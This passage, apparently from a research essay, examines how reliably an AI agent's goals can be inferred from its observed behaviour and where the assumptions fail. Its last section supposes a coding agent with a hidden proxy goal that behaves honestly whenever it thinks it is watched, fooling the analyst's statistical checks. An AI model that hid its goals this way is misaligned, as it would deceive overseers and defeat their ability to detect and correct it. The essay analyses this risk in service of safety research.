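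They acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards could avoid some of their negative results. If the true reward probably belongs to a limited set, and the analyst considers only that set, the model needs to be robust only within that set. The two-goal list for the coding agent is such a restriction. It prevents the analyst from inventing huge rewards that cancel out, but only by assuming that the true goal is on the list.

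### Doubtful assumptions about AI systems

Some of these assumptions are easier to satisfy with an AI system than with a person, because an analyst can collect much more data by running many copies of the system in different environments.

But Hong and colleagues' positive result is about typical data, and an investigation usually starts with an incident that was noticed because it was unusual. The guarantees also fail when the inferred goal has to transfer to new environments, which developers need because they test a system in one environment and release it into others. Bellot and colleagues found a similar limit when they assumed that the agent's world model is unknown. The discount factor is another problem, because nobody knows which value, if any, describes how a language model weighs later results against earlier ones.

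The most doubtful assumption is that the agent's departures from the model are unrelated to the analyst. Hong and colleagues dismiss their negative result partly because a natural bias is unlikely to affect exactly the actions the analyst observes. An AI system that wanted to hide its goal and knew when someone was watching could deliberately produce such a pattern.

Suppose the coding agent has the proxy goal but copies the behaviour of an honest agent with a β of 1 whenever it thinks someone is watching. Each watched session multiplies the odds of the proxy goal by 0.66 on average, so 20 typical sessions lower its probability from 5% to about 1 in 80,000. The Boltzmann model would fit the record perfectly, so a posterior predictive check would find nothing wrong. To detect the proxy goal, the analyst would need evidence from inside the system or from sessions in which the agent believed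 nobody was watching.
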